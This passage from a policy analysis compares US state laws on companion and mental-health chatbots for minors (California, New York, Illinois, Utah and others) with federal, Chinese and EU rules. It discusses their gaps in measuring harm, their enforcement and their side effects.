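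SB 1119 comes closer than SB 243 to requiring evidence about harm. Operators that allow children must assess the risks to them before releasing a new or substantially changed chatbot, and auditors must later describe how the company tested its protections. But a company can rely entirely on public benchmarks if it explains why it did no other evaluation. The July version would have required it to consider data from actual use. Benchmarks measure how a chatbot replies to prepared messages, so they can't show whether the children who use it are lonelier after six months.

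The first audits are due by 2029, but companies with less than $500 million in annual revenue are exempt until 2032. This exemption would cover a companion-chatbot company the size of Character.AI.

When a chatbot detects a credible and imminent threat of self-harm, the statute requires its operator either to notify a parent whose account is linked to the child's or to give the child a quick way to connect to a crisis line. Lecher instead describes alerting parents as mandatory. If an operator knows that a child has died or seriously harmed themselves because of conversations with the chatbot, it must notify a parent if practicable and keep the relevant records for at least three years.

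The law may also leave minors in California with fewer required protections in the first half of 2027 than they had in 2026. It deletes SB 243's duties towards known minors, including the three-hour reminder, without setting a later date for the deletion. California laws normally take effect on 1 January, but most of the replacement duties start in July.

#### New York's second law

New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed a second companion-chatbot law on 28 October 2026. From 1 January 2027, the New York State Senate's *S. 9051--B* (2026) prohibits operators from giving under-18s twelve kinds of "unsafe AI companion features". These include flattery, claims to have human emotions and encouragement to keep conversations secret. The law covers almost any generative chatbot that gives ongoing, adaptive replies, apart from limited business and research tools. Operators must check users' ages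 before offering these features and can't rely only on a user's claim to be an adult.

One of the twelve features covers replies that "optimize user engagement that supersede the covered AI companion's safety guardrails". To prove a breach, the attorney general would probably need internal records. For example, a log of candidate replies and their scores could prove that the software left out a helpline number required by the company's guardrails because the child was more likely to answer a different reply. If the company had never set a guardrail requiring a helpline number, there would be no guardrail to supersede. A careless company might therefore be harder to prosecute under this clause than a careful one, although the law separately bans replies that facilitate self-harm.

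Another clause in New York's text could weaken a safeguard by barring chatbots from using information about a child's mental health from any previous session, or from more than twelve hours earlier. OpenAI's safety summaries, for example, carry signs of suicide risk from one chat to another. New York's text has no express exception for safety, while California's limit on memory allows the use of information needed to keep a child safe.

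Jim Steyer of Common Sense Media called the New York law the country's strongest on AI safety for children, according to ABC News' *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids* (2026). Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum said that several categories were broad or undefined, which could complicate enforcement. The Business Council's *AI Chatbot Features Unsafe for Minors* (2026) argued that an earlier version would in effect ban minors from useful educational and research tools. A company could instead give children a plainer chatbot, but would need to decide, for instance, when a maths tutor's encouragement becomes flattery.

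The table compares the four laws.

| | California, SB 243 | New York, first law | California, SB 1119 | New York, second law |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | January 2026 | November 2025 | Mostly July 2027 | January 2027 |
| Main users protected | Everyone | Everyone | Under-18s | Under-18s |
| What companies must measure | Suicidal thoughts | No outcome | Risks to children | Users' ages |
| What they must report or publish | Referral count and protocols | No annual report | Safety policy and audit summary | No annual report |
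| Who can sue | Injured users | Attorney general | Public prosecutors and harmed children | Attorney general |
| Financial penalty or damages | At least $1,000 per violation | Up to $15,000 a day | Penalties up to $15,000 per child for each intentional violation | Up to $25,000 per violation |

None of them requires a company to find out whether its users became less lonely or depressed.

### Bans on AI therapy

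In August 2025 Illinois banned AI therapy unless a licensed professional conducts it. According to Moen, even licensed clinicians can't let AI make treatment decisions, hold therapeutic conversations or "detect emotions or mental states". They can use AI on recorded or transcribed sessions if the client consents in writing. Each violation carries a penalty of up to $10,000.

The Illinois ban depends on who provides the therapy, regardless of whether it works. A product like Therabot would probably break the law even if a clinician read every message, because the chatbot itself would be talking to the patient.

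Rhode Island adopted a very similar ban in June 2026, and Vermont passed its own version that month. Nevada's law, in force since July 2025, prohibits companies from presenting AI as a therapist, psychiatrist or doctor. It also prohibits offering a system "specifically programmed" to provide what would count as professional mental health care if a person provided it. Tennessee's much narrower rule bars companies from advertising AI as a qualified mental health professional. Tobey and colleagues also list laws on AI therapy in Delaware and Maine.

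Utah allows mental-health chatbots but regulates them. The chatbot must disclose that it is AI before a person first uses it, after seven days away and whenever the user asks. The company may not sell users' health information or messages, or use the messages to target advertisements. It gains a legal defence if it files a safety policy with the state. The policy must cover topics including testing and the involvement of licensed therapists, and explain how the company puts users' mental health and safety ahead of engagement metrics or profit. This encourages companies to state their priorities, but a written policy doesn't prove that staff follow it.

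Some companion laws also restrict chatbot therapy for children. Connecticut's law prohibits offering a companion chatbot to a minor if its maker could reasonably foresee that it is capable of "offering mental health services", with narrow exceptions. Almost any modern language model can attempt to offer such services, so companies will have to restrict their chatbots strongly or exclude minors. California's SB 1119 makes an exception for chatbots designed for diagnosis or treatment that the FDA regulates as medical devices. Few companies could use this exception, since the FDA has authorised no chatbot for mental health care.

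#### Whether bans move people to general-purpose chatbots

A company that offered Nevadans a chatbot programmed to treat panic attacks would probably break state law. A general-purpose chatbot could suggest the same breathing exercises, as long as it didn't claim to be a therapist. The ban would therefore remove the chatbot whose maker was more likely to have tested it for panic attacks.

The best available evidence on what users turn to after losing a mental-health chatbot comes from Britain, where Slingshot AI withdrew Ash for reasons other than a state ban. Few former users answered the company's survey, but more of those who did had come to rely on general-purpose AI than on a private therapist.

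Supporters of a ban can answer that a chatbot sold as therapy may persuade people to delay seeing a clinician, while fewer people would mistake ChatGPT for a clinician. Clinicians can also lose their licence if they harm a patient. The benefits lost under a ban are uncertain, since the 2026 meta-analysis found small effects and most of its trials had a high risk of bias.

A law could reduce false claims, as Tennessee's advertising rule does, without removing tested products. A ban on AI therapy could exempt products with good evidence from independent trials. Illinois could require the makers of such products to have a clinician on call and to report how many patients got worse.

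### Federal action, China and the EU

Congress had passed no chatbot law by late October 2026, according to Moen. In October 2025, Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced the GUARD Act, which would ban AI companions for minors and require age verification. The CHATBOT Act, which Ted Cruz and Brian Schatz introduced in April 2026, relies more on parents. It would let them set time limits and turn off rewards and push notifications, according to *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn’t) Address Chatbot Safety for Children* (Ambrose, 2026).

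The FTC has asked some of the questions that state laws leave out. In September 2025 it ordered Alphabet, Character.AI, Instagram, Meta, OpenAI, Snap and xAI to explain how they make money from engagement and how they test for harm before and after release. It also asked how they approve characters and enforce age limits. The answers could show whether company staff had evidence of harm when they chose a more engaging product. The FTC does not appear to have published any findings. Its report on an earlier study of this kind, covering social media and video streaming, came almost four years after the orders.

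In October 2026 the FTC reportedly sent new demands to OpenAI and Anthropic, each more than 50 pages long. Zweifel-Keegan reports in *A view from DC* that the demands cover security incidents, safeguards, marketing and privacy. Unlike the 2025 orders, they are investigative demands to individual companies and can lead to enforcement.

China's internet regulator published draft rules for human-like AI services in December 2025. Providers would have to watch for signs of dependence and remind users to pause after two hours of continuous use. If a user explicitly threatened suicide, a person would have to take over the conversation, and the provider would have to contact a guardian or emergency contact. The draft would also prohibit providers from obstructing users who want to leave, and from designing services with the goal of making users dependent or replacing their social contact.

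These proposals went further than SB 243. A human can ask follow-up questions and notice when a helpline number hasn't helped, but a service the size of ChatGPT might need thousands of staff to do this. Watching for dependence also means continuously analysing users' emotions, which seriously intrudes on private conversations. The ban on obstructing users who try to leave a conversation would be easier to check, because anyone can say goodbye and record the reply.

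Since February 2025, the EU's AI Act has banned purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques that materially distort people's behaviour by impairing their ability to make an informed decision. The ban applies only if the technique leads people to a decision they would not otherwise have made and causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm. The Act separately bans exploiting vulnerabilities such as age or disability in ways that cause such harm. Fines can reach €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

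An A/B test could prove that a chatbot's clingy goodbye changes users' behaviour, but delaying their exit by a minute is not significant harm. The case against a company would be stronger if its records showed that the same technique led vulnerable users to stop treatment or give up contact with friends. Regulators do not have to prove that the company intended this, because the ban covers a technique's effect as well as its objective.

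### Disclosure, time limits and enforcement

Every companion law that Tobey and colleagues examined requires some disclosure that the chatbot is AI, but most users already know this. Disclosure can correct a false belief, but it doesn't stop people from becoming attached to a chatbot they know is artificial. Participants in the British trial of warm and cold chatbots had agreed to talk to an AI for four weeks, and warmer versions still increased their wish for AI companionship.

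Some users do come to believe that their chatbot is a real person. The California legislature's 2025 analysis says this happened to the Belgian man who used Chai. A notice that the chatbot is not human might help someone who is starting to believe this, and it costs almost nothing. It could also upset a lonely user or become so familiar that nobody reads it. Companies could test for these effects by randomly varying how often the notice appears, then asking users what they believe about the chatbot and how they feel.

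Ambrose, writing for a technology policy think tank, advises against warning labels, time limits and age checks for all users. Ambrose recommends better parental controls and a setting on a child's device that signals to apps that the user is underage. The setting would collect less personal information than checking everyone's age, but it works only if parents know about it and use it, while California's default limits apply even if a parent does nothing. The two-hour limit is easy to avoid because a child who reaches it in one company's app can switch to another's.

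Referral is another weak point in many laws, because a user may keep expressing suicidal thoughts after seeing a helpline number. Oregon's law requires companies to use clinical best practices to decide how the chatbot should intervene further in such cases. Colorado and Georgia also require procedures for users who show repeated or severe signs of crisis. These rules go beyond referral, but they don't require companies to find out whether the user recovered.

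Laws can make safeguards harder to reverse. In Character.AI's bankruptcy, 40 attorneys general objected that its restrictions on minors were voluntary and that a buyer could reverse them, according to the Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Seeks Consumer Protections in Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026).

The best-known state lawsuits so far rely mainly on older laws. All eight states that sued OpenAI in October 2026 used their consumer protection laws. Zweifel-Keegan reports that the states want civil penalties, data deletion and court orders that could halt some AI testing until safeguards are in place.

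Montana also relies on its privacy law, which bars companies from using a design feature without consent to "significantly increase, sustain, or extend a minor's use" of their services. The state could use a company's own A/B test to prove a breach, for example if teenagers randomly assigned a feature stayed 20% longer than those without it. The rule could also discourage companies from running such tests on minors or keeping the results.

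No published study appears to have measured whether any of these laws improved users' mental health. Because the laws start on different dates, researchers could survey teenagers in Colorado, Oregon and Washington before and after the 2027 laws take effect, and compare them with teenagers in similar states that have no such law. They would need to ask about loneliness, symptoms and time with friends as well as chatbot use, because teenagers who spend less time on one app may move to another.
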